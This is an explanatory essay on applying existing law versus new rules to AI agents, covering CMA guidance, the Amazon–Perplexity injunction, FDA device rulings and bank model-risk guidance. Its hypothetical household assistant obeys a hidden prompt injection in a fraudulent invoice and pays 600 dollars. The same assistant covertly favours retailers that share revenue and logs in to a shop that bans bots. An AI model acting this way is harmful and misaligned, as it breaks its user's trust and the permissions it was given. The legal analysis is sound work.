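# Applying existing regulation to AI agents versus writing new rules

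## What does it mean to apply an existing rule to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer program that can plan a task and carry it out over many steps with little human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process refunds and buy goods. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in June 2026 that few laws or court decisions in the United States mention agents by name. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) found no legislation in Britain aimed specifically at AI. Regulators and courts in both countries have mostly relied on laws written for other things, such as medical devices, unfair trading and defective products. The European Union has the AI Act, but lawmakers drafted it before agents were widely used. Whether existing law is enough depends on what each rule requires when applied to an agent, and on which harms no rule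 covers.

### Language models and agents

Present-day agents are built around a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. A bank's credit-scoring model, by contrast, turns data about a loan applicant into a number. The bank can later compare those numbers with the loans that went bad, but there is no similar record of right answers for checking a letter or a plan. The leading language models are also general-purpose, meaning that their makers didn't build them for a single use and that other companies build products on them.

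A language model on its own only answers, and it becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists the usual parts: the model, which determines the next step; tools such as database queries, web requests, email and running code; and a long-term memory of earlier conversations and retrieved documents. The user describes a task in ordinary words, the model outputs a step, a tool executes it, and the result is added to the text the model uses to produce the next step. Nobody fixes the steps in advance, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can differ, and a run can take a handful of steps or thousands. Information the agent fetches early in a run can also turn up later in an email or a payment. One test run without problems is therefore weaker evidence about the next run than it would be for ordinary software.

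Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a system that acts on its surroundings with some autonomy and uses tools to reach a goal, and "agentic AI" for several such agents working together. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets criteria for inclusion in its survey of 30 products instead of adding another definition. For example, an agent had to make at least three tool calls without help and be able to change things on a computer, not merely converse.

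That last condition matters most to lawyers. A chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on its words, but an agent can do harm directly. Baker McKenzie describes agents as moving AI from content into conduct, and so into the law of contract, tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), agency and computer access. Human supervision of that conduct varies by product. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet browser, once started, gave the user no way to intervene before the task ended.

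### Developer, deployer and user

Srinivasan (2026) describes the chain that most writing on AI liability assumes, in which a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it, and a user directs it. More precisely, the developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model, and the deployer is the business that uses an AI system, often one built on a model bought from a developer. Sources define these roles differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI as a developer. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider of a model from the provider of a system built on it, and both from the deployer.

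The split matters in practice because so few companies are at the top of the chain. Nearly all of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A business that deploys such an agent cannot inspect the underlying model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that the developer cannot foresee every risk either, because some risks arise only from the tools and setting that a later company adds. Srinivasan thinks the idea of a chain is already out of date, because agents from different suppliers now pass work to one another.

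### A household assistant

Suppose a small company sells a household assistant by subscription. The company, which is the deployer, built the assistant on a general-purpose model that it rents from a large developer. In its advertising, the company promises help with errands and paperwork. The user, a parent, has connected the assistant to her email, her bank account and her accounts with several shops. She gives it four tasks, and all four go wrong.

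Her bank has charged her for a gym membership she cancelled. The assistant writes to dispute the charge, but it gives the wrong cancellation date and relies on a rule that does not exist. The bank, which uses its own language model to sort complaints, rejects the claim, and by the time the parent notices, the deadline for disputes has passed. Invented law is a familiar problem, and Smakman mentions several British lawyers who cited non-existent cases in 2025. There is also not much of a quality standard for a tool like this one. According to New Law Journal's *Regulator finds gaps in AI safeguards*, researchers working for the Legal Services Board, which oversees legal regulation in England and Wales, found that almost all the standards for consumer legal-advice tools were either made for other purposes or non-binding.

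In March the parent told the assistant to keep the household bills paid. In June a fraudster emails a false invoice containing a hidden line of text. The model treats the text as an instruction, and the assistant sends 600 dollars to the fraudster's account. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Researchers showed in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. The standing instruction is a problem even without a fraudster. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, has observed that authority and intent can become unclear as an agent keeps working after its first prompt, and it suggests permissions that expire when the task is done. The parent's chance of a refund may depend on whether she authorised the June payment.

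A mother asks an AI assistant how much medicine to give her child, who has a fever. The assistant replies with the adult dose, she gives it, and the child ends up in hospital. The assistant only supplied words that a person then acted on, and the deployer never offered the assistant as a medical product.

Finally, she asks for the cheapest suitable car seat. The assistant buys one that costs 40 dollars more than the same seat elsewhere, because the deployer has set it to favour retailers that share revenue with the company. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes this arrangement, made through settings the user never sees. To complete the purchase, the assistant also signs in to her account at a shop that forbids automated buyers.

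Real agents have failed in similarly odd ways. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic's second attempt, with better models and a second agent as supervisor, went much better in its own offices, but the same system lost over 1,000 dollars at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console. The sums were trivial and the models are now old, but the unevenness carries over to the household. Anthropic could infer little from good performance on one errand about how the system would do on the next.

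### How law meets a new technology

The quickest legal response is guidance, a regulator's published view of what the law requires. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, issued *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance is not itself binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it shows businesses how the CMA is likely to use its powers.

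Enforcement goes further, because a regulator or prosecutor brings a case under existing law. In June 2026 a US presidential order directed the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully. The order did not change the definition of the crime.

Courts then decide what a rule's words mean. In March 2026, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which had been logging in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request, the trade site PYMNTS reported. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, forbids access without authorisation. Perplexity's users had authorised the agent, but the judge thought that was probably not enough because Amazon had not. The injunction is on hold pending an appeal, according to Baker McKenzie, so whether a user's permission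 is enough remains undecided.

Guidance, enforcement and court rulings can extend a law by interpretation, without changing its text. How far they can extend it depends on the wording, and there are legal limits to how far a judge may stretch it. Some old wording is broad enough to cover AI agents. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents", meaning automated means that can start an action without a person reviewing it at the time. A contract does not fail merely because such an agent made it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The agent that bought the car seat easily fits the definition, but a court would have to decide whether the purchase is attributable to the parent, who asked for the cheapest one.

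When an existing statute's wording doesn't cover a case, a legislature can amend the statute or pass a new one. The EU amended its Product Liability Directive, and the law firm Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the revised version with English law. The EU also passed a new statute, the AI Act. The distinction between amending old law and writing new law is not always sharp. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, is a new law, but it works within existing tort law. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still make arguments about causation, foreseeability and shared fault.

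New statutes such as the EU's AI Act need interpreting when applied to agents, just as older laws do. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026).

### Four questions to ask of any rule

Rules that seem as different as bank supervision and product liability can be compared by asking what triggers the rule, who bears the duty, what evidence satisfies it, and what remedy follows a breach. The CMA's guidance covers all four. The rule applies when a business deals with consumers, whether through a person or a machine, and the business bears the duty. As evidence of care, the CMA expects testing before launch, regular review by someone with suitable experience, and quick correction of faults. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

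Other regimes often apply based on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose its maker gives it. In UK law, an assistant is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and Smakman thinks one sold for "wellbeing or emotional support" would probably not qualify. This test suits a thermometer better than a general-purpose model, which will answer medical questions however its maker advertises it.

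Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* starts from the principle that liability falls on people and institutions, not machines. Several people or institutions could still be liable, and a country can choose different ones in different branches of its law. The CMA's comparison of an AI agent to an employee does not hold in English tort law. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs without being at fault itself, but an AI system is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong for which someone else is liable. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports this as the view of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers that published a statement on AI liability in July 2026. Anyone who sues the deployer in negligence must therefore show that the deployer itself was careless.

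A regulator expects a company to show that it complied, but in court the injured person has to prove a breach and the resulting harm. Strict liability for defective products removes part of that burden, because the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Remedies include compensation, fines and orders that stop the agent altogether, as in the Amazon case. A fine paid to the state does not compensate the person harmed, such as the parent who lost 600 dollars.

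### Three kinds of coverage gap

A coverage gap is a harm or activity that no rule covers, or that a rule covers in theory but not in practice. The two kinds of gap need different fixes.

Sometimes an existing rule does not apply. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but in the Taskforce's opinion it covers AI only inside a physical product such as a robot, because pure software is probably not "goods". The household assistant is pure software, so the parent would probably have no claim under the Act for the wrong dose, even if the defect were obvious. She would have one only if the Act were amended to cover software or courts read it more broadly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to review the point.

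In other cases the rule applies, but nobody can meet it or test whether someone has. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Gardhouse and colleagues ask what accuracy could mean for an agent that allocates scarce housing aid, which has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local policy and has no single correct decision to reach. Injured people also have trouble checking whether a company complied. Smakman writes that UK data-protection rights entitle them to general information about how a company processes their data, but not to an account of what the assistant did in their case. The standard of care is also unsettled, and it is unclear whether a developer that fails to prevent invented answers has been careless. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents they studied, though companies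 may have run tests without publishing the results. Better logs, agreed tests and disclosure duties would do more to close these gaps than a statute with a wider scope.

A rule can also apply clearly but go unenforced. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* reports that many UK regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to police AI in their fields. Of the examples here, the car seat purchase is the most likely to be affected. The CMA's guidance tells businesses that run deal-comparison services to disclose their links with suppliers, so a hidden preference for retailers that pay looks like a breach. But each buyer loses 40 dollars without knowing it, so hardly anyone will sue. If the regulator has no staff to examine the assistant's settings, the practice will continue even if Parliament passes a second law against it.

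Some of the disagreement about whether existing law is adequate comes from confusing these gaps. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* deals with non-deliberate harm and concludes that the common law can cope. A few months earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body where Smakman works, had concluded that the law of England and Wales gives "insufficient protection" against harm from AI assistants, a finding set out in the law firm Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants*. The Taskforce was mainly asking whether legal principles extend to AI, and for the most part they do. The institute followed four imagined users, one of whom had an assistant that handled purchases and investments, and looked for a way each could obtain redress in practice. The two overlap on proof. The Law Gazette reported that the Taskforce also expects "liability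 gaps" where a claimant has to show what caused an autonomous system's decision.

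## What are the arguments for each approach, and how far can old law be stretched?

Lawyers had much the same argument about the internet in the 1990s. At a University of Chicago conference on the law of cyberspace, Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued that no such subject existed.

### The law of the horse

Easterbrook (1996), in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, argued that a course collecting court cases about horses would teach students very little. People sell horses, race them, get kicked by them and pay vets to treat them, but courts decide the resulting cases using general rules about sales and injuries. He thought the same of computer networks, and said lawmakers should develop a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it online.

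His second argument was that where nobody knows the best rule, it is better to let people make their own arrangements. He expected whatever he knew about networks to be out of date within five years, and he thought lawyers' predictions about technology were usually wrong. "The blind are not good trailblazers," he wrote. Courts had not even settled how copyright applied to the photocopier.

Easterbrook did accept some legislation. He wanted Congress to clarify an author's right to control distribution if the internet had made it unclear. He also wanted property rights in domain names, which would go to whoever registered first. He reasoned that clear rights would let people bargain to a good result, but that works only for people who can bargain. The parent cannot negotiate over her household assistant's preference for certain retailers if she does not know about it, and a child who receives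 an adult dose has not bargained with anyone.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who was in the audience, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) that software regulates behaviour too. Law, social norms, prices and physical barriers such as walls all constrain people. Online, the companies that write the code decide what the barriers are. A ban on selling pornography to minors worked in shops, where sellers could see that a customer was a child, but failed online in the 1990s, when websites had no way to tell, even if the ban's wording covered both. Legislators could adapt the law to the technology or use the law to change the technology, for example by encouraging browsers that signal that the user is a minor.

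Agents fit this account well. Whether a user can stop a purchase at checkout depends more on the agent's design than on any statute, and awarding damages for one bad purchase doesn't change that design. The Regulatory Review describes the AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, which would change it. The bill would require consumer agents to keep records of what they did and to work under authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable.

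Lessig also warned that a law aimed at code can do more than its purpose requires. A digital identity card that certifies only age is enough to keep children off certain sites, but one that also certifies name and citizenship makes many other kinds of control possible. Records of an AI agent's actions carry a similar risk, because they would show in detail how a household lives.

Easterbrook's argument is stronger when an agent does something a person could have done, such as sending a misleading letter, while Lessig's is stronger when the harm depends on how a company built the product.

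### When does a new technology create a legal problem?

Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a Vermont justice of the peace who declined to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, uses the story to show that the absence of a rule about a technology is usually not a problem. She identifies four situations that do cause problems. Lawmakers may want a special rule to restrict or encourage the technology. It may be unclear how an existing rule applies. A rule may clearly apply but cover too much or too little for its purpose. Or the reason for a rule may have disappeared.

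Unclear rules are the most common complaint, and Bennett Moses gives examples of how they arise. In vitro fertilisation made the word "mother" ambiguous, since one woman could supply the egg and another give birth. A Tennessee trial judge treated a divorcing couple's frozen embryos as children, whose custody depended on their best interests, but the state's highest court later held that the embryos were neither persons nor property. In Illinois, judges had to decide whether a railway line was more like private land or a public road. They ruled for the railway in two cases but gave a different answer to that question in the later one.

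Careful drafting can reduce this uncertainty only where the drafter can foresee the problem. A council that bans vehicles from a park can specify whether the ban covers bicycles, but not whether it covers a machine nobody has imagined. Bennett Moses therefore doubts that "technology-neutral" wording alone will keep a statute up to date. She puts more weight on institutions that revisit the law, including courts, agencies and law reform bodies.

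*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) separates three questions that lawyers often run together: what the law is, what it should be, and who should decide. Its example is a speed limit applied to a self-driving car. The wording probably covers the car, but whether it should depends on the limit's purpose. A limit set for human reaction times makes less sense for a computer, while one set to reduce pollution makes as much sense as before. A court can apply the limit but not rewrite it. A legislature can rewrite it but may lack expertise, and a road safety agency may not know enough about robotics.

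### The case for existing law

Regulators can use existing law immediately, without waiting for new legislation. In April 2023 four US agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, issued a joint statement that their existing powers covered automated systems as they did other practices. But it can take decades to learn whether a regulator's interpretation of the law will hold up in court. The Food and Drug Administration first suggested in 1992 that it could regulate laboratories' own tests as medical devices, and a court rejected the idea in 2025.

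The statement also ruled out using an algorithm as an excuse. A lender that discriminates breaks the same law whether it uses an algorithm or decides by hand. Hardly anyone disputes this, and California's AB 316 applies similar thinking to civil claims. But a company can know that a duty covers its agent without knowing how much testing would satisfy that duty.

General rules also have the advantage of treating technologies alike. If one rule on misleading sales covers a clerk, a website and an agent, no seller gains by switching between them. But general wording can rest on an assumption about people. In an article summarised by The Regulatory Review, Christoph Busch points out that EU consumer law relies on giving information to a buyer who reads it and thinks about it. A shop can comply by sending every required disclosure to the household assistant, which leaves the parent unprotected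 if they never see any of it.

Maarten Herbosch would refine tested tort doctrine instead of rebuilding it, according to The Regulatory Review. He criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. In his view, courts could treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect. When causation is hard to prove, they could borrow from medical malpractice law, since patients often can't show exactly what went wrong either. The manufacturing defect suggestion is the less convincing of the two, because a language model trained on accurate medical texts can still produce the wrong dose. Judges would also have to adopt Herbosch's refinements one case at a time, so his approach needs legal change too, though less than writing new rules would.

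Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and sees technology-specific laws as the danger. He traces a pattern from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. He argues that the resulting laws protect established companies, suppress experiments and replace durable principles with brittle rules. An agent law that required expensive audits could well favor established companies, because large developers could afford the audits more easily than small deployers could.

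But leaving the law alone also favours those who profit from a technology. Crootof and Ard point out that a permissive approach puts the burden of seeking new rules on the people the technology harms, while a precautionary approach puts it on those who profit. Thousands of parents who each overpaid 40 dollars for a car seat are unlikely to organise, whereas a few large companies facing an unnecessary rule will hire lobbyists. Law that is too lenient may therefore last longer than law that is too strict, at least where the harm is small for each person and widely spread.

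Old rules can also fit new technology poorly. Crootof and Ard describe two naval treaties from the 1930s that required submarines, like surface warships, to get a merchant ship's passengers and crew to safety before sinking it. Submarines have no room for the extra people, and navies widely ignored the rule in the Second World War. The treaties technically remain in force for the states that signed them.

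### The case for new law

A statute can warn people before they act. When judges extend the common law, they apply the extended rule to something that has already happened, so a deployer may learn its duty only by losing a case. But a new statute can also be vague, as the EU AI Act's accuracy requirement is for agents. Clear warning depends on precise wording, which lawmakers can add to an old statute as easily as to a new one.

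Democratic authority is a stronger reason. Deciding how much risk a household should bear so that companies can sell cheaper assistants means weighing some people's interests against others', and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. Easterbrook replied that interest groups dominate legislation, citing the special provision for agricultural fairs in US copyright law. Legislatures also fail to decide such questions. Congress repeatedly considered bills on laboratory tests without passing one, and the AI AGENT Act is still only a bill.

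New law can also place duties on the developer. Existing duties often fall on the business that deals with the customer, even when only the developer could have prevented the fault. Christina Lee, whose work The Regulatory Review also covers, calls developers "shadow principals". In law, an agent owes loyalty to the principal it acts for. A developer influences what the assistant does long after the sale, but agency law has no category for the developer's role, so a court has no clear basis for holding the developer to a duty of loyalty. Lee would adapt the existing duties of loyalty, which shows that one can accept that this gap exists without wanting a separate AI code.

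The best argument for new law is that it can prevent harm. Compensation can fully make up for a loss of 600 dollars, but only in part for a child's injury, and if a harm is large enough, the company responsible can't pay for it. A legislature can require tests or approval before release, which a court deciding a negligence claim normally can't. Some existing statutes, including medical device law, already impose such requirements, so prevention is a reason for new legislation only where no such statute applies.

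Prevention also requires knowing what to prevent, which was Easterbrook's worry. Crootof and Ard quote the technology scholar David Collingridge, who argued that people can't predict a technology's effects early on, and that by the time they discover the bad ones, the technology is too deeply embedded to control easily. Duties to keep records and report incidents are useful early because they produce information about those effects, and lawmakers can impose them without predicting exactly how agents will fail.

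### Legal limits on stretching

Even when extending an old rule would be good policy, a regulator may lack the power to do it. In 1916 a federal court in Montana considered a law that let officials seize wagons carrying liquor into prohibited areas. Crootof and Ard report that the court refused to apply it to a car, although the car served the same purpose as a wagon.

US agencies now have less room to stretch old statutes than they had under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. It required judges to accept the responsible agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was permissible. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term. But an agency that wants to extend an old word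 to AI agents has to convince a court that its reading is the best one. If Congress passes a new law on agents and leaves "agent" vague, judges will likewise decide what it means unless Congress has given that job to a regulator.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political significance must also show that Congress clearly authorised it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old provision of the Clean Air Act to shift the power industry away from coal. The doctrine would very probably be an issue if an agency relied on a consumer statute to license all general-purpose models, but it is unlikely to be one if the agency only fined a single deceptive shopping agent.

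Regulators must also give fair notice before they punish. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside findings against the broadcasters Fox and ABC because the Federal Communications Commission had changed its policy on brief swearing and nudity after the programmes aired. A regulator that decides for the first time that an old rule covers agents may therefore be unable to fine companies for earlier conduct. Fair notice is a much smaller obstacle to private claims for compensation, where courts regularly apply new rulings to past events.

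Guidance avoids some of these problems because it imposes no penalty itself, but that also makes it weak. Bank supervisors' guidance on quantitative models, for example, is not binding by itself. The EEOC wrote in a 1995 manual that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected people whose genes put them at risk of a disease they did not yet have. Bennett Moses explains that the Supreme Court later seemed to reject that view, because the Act refers to an impairment that "limits" a person's life now. Congress passed a separate law on genetic discrimination in 2008. Regulators can also withdraw guidance as quickly as they issue it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had signed the 2023 joint statement, withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025.

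These limits are mostly American. British judges also decide for themselves what a statute means, but they can read it broadly when its purpose is clear. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 defined an embryo in terms of completed fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. A High Court judge held in November 2001 that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning within weeks. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the Act had covered cloned embryos all along, because Parliament had meant to protect live human embryos created outside the body.

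### How a court refused to extend "device"

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. Some early tests for genetic mutations linked to breast cancer began this way. Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, but the FDA chose not to enforce device rules against most of these tests. Laboratories answered mainly to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services under a separate statute on laboratory quality. Meanwhile, the tests grew from small in-house procedures into automated operations that laboratories marketed nationally.

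In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to close what it saw as a gap. The rule added ten words to the agency's definition of diagnostic products, which it counts as devices: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA estimated that the change would affect about 79,000 existing tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades. Laboratory groups sued, and on March 31, 2025, Sean Jordan, a federal judge in Texas, struck the rule down. Papagiannopoulos explains the judge's reasoning in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*.

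The judge started with the statutory definition of a device, which lists items such as instruments, machines and implants, and ends with any "other similar or related article". Every item on the list is a physical object, and he read "article" the same way. A device therefore had to be a tangible product, and he regarded a laboratory's test as a professional service.

The FDA replied that a test consists of physical things, chemicals and instruments, that work together as a "test system". Judge Jordan answered that a radiologist uses a device, the X-ray machine, but provides a service by reading the X-ray, and that a surgeon's operation does not become a device because it involves instruments and sutures. On the FDA's theory, he thought, almost any medical procedure would count as manufacturing a device. He accepted that a packaged test kit is a device, but said the FDA had used a term it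 invented to treat the kit and the laboratory's work as the same thing.

The judge also considered the main statute on laboratories, which Congress passed in 1988, twelve years after the device amendments. He reasoned that much of it would have been pointless if the FDA already had power over the tests. The FDA argued that the laboratory statute concerned how well a laboratory performs a test, while the device law concerned whether the test's design gives clinically valid results, but he was not persuaded. Device violations can be crimes, and on the FDA's reading a whole profession had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only by the agency's decision not to enforce it.

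He did not need the major questions doctrine, because he found the text clear enough. He cancelled the rule nationwide, the government did not appeal, and the FDA formally rescinded it in September 2025. Papagiannopoulos thinks the outcome might have been different under *Chevron*, when the FDA needed only a permissible reading of the law. For most of these tests, there is still no federal rule requiring proof that a result is a reliable guide to the patient's condition, which is the problem that had worried the FDA.

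### What the ruling could mean for software

Software is not tangible in the ordinary sense, so a developer could cite the ruling to argue that a language model is not a device. One of the precedents Judge Jordan relied on, *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), supports this argument. In that case, an appeals court held that digital files sent over the internet were not "articles" under a trade statute. But Judge Jordan's case concerned laboratories, and he did not decide whether software can be a device. The argument that the FDA has no power over any software is weak, because Congress has amended the device definition to exclude certain software functions, which would make little sense if no software could be a device.

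The distinction between products and services may matter more. Papagiannopoulos suggests that companies could invoke it in disputes over telemedicine and over software that helps clinicians decide. If a doctor asks a language model for advice and then chooses a treatment, the choice is a service, like the radiologist's reading. The model could still be a device, like the X-ray machine. The household assistant would be harder to bring within the ruling, because no professional stands between its answer and the child. Judge Jordan defined the service he was protecting as the work of trained people in a single laboratory at a doctor's request. That definition does not describe a model's answers, even if the developer calls them a "service."

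The decision comes from one trial court and does not bind other judges. Its method is likely to matter more than its result, because after *Loper Bright* any court reviewing an agency's new reading of a statute will start with the text and consider what else Congress has enacted.

### Choosing between interpretation and new law

The first question is whether the wording of an existing law can cover the new case, because the merits of extending the law don't matter if a court won't accept the extension. The hidden retailer preference is a good candidate for interpretation because consumer law already forbids misleading buyers. The wrong-dose case is a poor candidate under the UK's Consumer Protection Act because guidance can't make software count as "goods".

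Even if an old law's wording fits an agent, its purpose has to fit as well. Crootof and Ard recommend looking at the features that matter to the particular rule, so the same agent can resemble an employee for one purpose and a tool for another. They also want lawyers to admit when they are choosing between comparisons. Asking whether an agent is more like an employee or a product suggests that one must be right, while asking whether it is like either leaves room for a new rule. Early comparisons can affect later cases. US courts applied an old tort about interfering with someone's goods to spam, and then also to useful programs that collect information from websites.

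Interpreting existing law also makes mistakes easier to correct. Easterbrook wanted initial rules that people could easily reverse. A regulator can correct guidance in a few weeks, while a statute may stay in force long after people have forgotten why it passed. This favours interpretation while agents are changing quickly and the harms are small enough to compensate. The argument is much weaker where the first serious failure could be irreversible.

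Legislators can also make a new law easier to correct. Crootof and Ard describe several ways to do this, such as an expiry date that forces a fresh vote, or a power for an agency to update the details. US copyright law, for example, bans breaking digital locks, and officials consider new exemptions every three years. Legislators must also decide how broad the law should be. A park authority can ban one model of rifle, all guns, all weapons or anything dangerous. Each broader ban covers more future inventions but makes it less clear what visitors may bring. Similarly, a law that names today's shopping agents would be clear to the companies selling them but might not cover whatever replaces them.

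## Do bank rules for numerical models cover language models and agents?

Banks used computer models for important decisions long before they had language models, and their supervisors set out in some detail how to check them. In the United States, three federal agencies do most of this supervision: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, the Federal Reserve, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on models in April 2011, usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. Banks and their examiners later stretched this guidance to cover language models. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with guidance that leaves out AI agents and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

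### How a bank checks a quantitative model

Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or misstates its accounts because a model is wrong or someone misuses it. For example, a bank that uses a statistical model to predict defaults from borrowers' income, debts and payment history could lose money if the model is wrong. The basic method for controlling model risk changed little between 2011 and 2026, and the current version is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

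The bank first decides whether it has a model. The default model counts because it applies statistical theory to produce an estimate, whereas a spreadsheet that only adds up a borrower's debts does not. The bank then enters the model in an inventory of those it is using or building, with enough detail for a reader to understand the risks. The amount of checking depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on it. A model that prices most of the bank's mortgages deserves a thorough review, but the bank may do little more than list a trivial one and watch for wider use.

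Banks normally validate a model before first using it. As part of validation, reviewers assess the model's conceptual soundness by asking why the builders chose these variables, what they assumed, and whether the data resemble the people who will apply for loans. Reviewers cannot judge some complex models on theory alone, so for these the agencies suggest interpretability measures, which can show what drives a result, or a comparison with other models. Validation also includes outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. The bank keeps monitoring the model after launch because customers and markets change.

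All of this depends on what the agencies call "effective challenge", which means review by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. The same principles apply when a bank buys a model, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret. The agencies advise the bank to learn what it can about the design and then check the results itself.

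### A test with a clear answer

Suppose the model predicts that 2% of 10,000 new loans will default within a year. The bank should expect about 200 defaults, but the actual number will vary by chance. If the loans default independently of each other, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically falls from its average, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. In about 95% of years, the count would fall between 173 and 227. If 260 borrowers default, the count is more than four standard deviations too high, and a correct model would produce a miss that large less than once in 10,000 years.

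Real borrowers don't default independently, because a recession hits many of them at once. If the true default rate moves from year to year by about half a percentage point around 2%, the standard deviation of the number of defaults rises from 14 to about 52, and 260 defaults is no longer surprising. Reviewers can check for this, for example by looking at how other lenders' loans performed in the same year. They may conclude that the model is bad, or that it predicts an average year well but needs an adjustment for downturns. They can reach either conclusion because the bank eventually records whether each loan defaulted.

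### How banks stretched the 2011 guidance

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be judgements, such as an analyst's opinion of a company's managers, but the output had to be quantitative. A letter telling a customer that the bank has rejected her dispute is not a quantitative estimate.

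One could argue that language models met the definition anyway, because they calculate a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next, and those probabilities are numerical estimates based on statistics. But the bank relies on the letter, not on those probabilities, and a model can give a high probability to a false sentence.

A better argument rested on the purpose of the guidance, which was to stop banks from relying on output that no one had properly checked. The OCC took a similar position in a 2021 handbook for examiners, which said that even if an AI system did not meet the definition of a model, the bank should manage it in proportion to the risk of the function it supported. A bank therefore had good reason to add a customer-service chatbot to its model inventory and have it reviewed by the same people who reviewed its loan-default model. By early 2026, the 2011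 guidance was the main framework that supervisors applied to generative AI in banks, and there were no formal rules specific to AI.

Extending the rules by interpretation was easy because no court had to accept the new reading. Banks could follow a familiar routine of listing their systems and having someone independent examine each one. The reviewers still had to work out how to test written output, such as a letter.

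### Testing an agent that handles disputes

The parent with the household assistant disputed a gym charge, and her bank, using its own language model, rejected the claim. Suppose the bank now gives an agent the whole job. The agent handles 100,000 claims a year. For each one, it reads the customer's message, looks up the account, checks the merchant's records, decides the claim and writes back. The bank could compare the 260 defaults with an expected number, but it has no count of the agent's wrong decisions to make the same comparison.

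Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute because the number of overturned decisions understates the number of wrong ones. A customer who gets a confident letter citing a rule that doesn't exist may believe it, or may miss the deadline as the parent did, and the bank will record the case as closed. The number of overturned decisions could even fall because the agent's letters had become more persuasive.

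The bank can have experienced staff grade a random sample of cases instead. Graders will sometimes disagree about whether a refusal was fair or an explanation clear, so the bank needs a written scoring guide and has to measure how often two graders agree. A letter can also give the right decision for the wrong reason, or contain nine true statements and one false one. Someone has to decide which of these mistakes matter, a question that rarely comes up with loan defaults.

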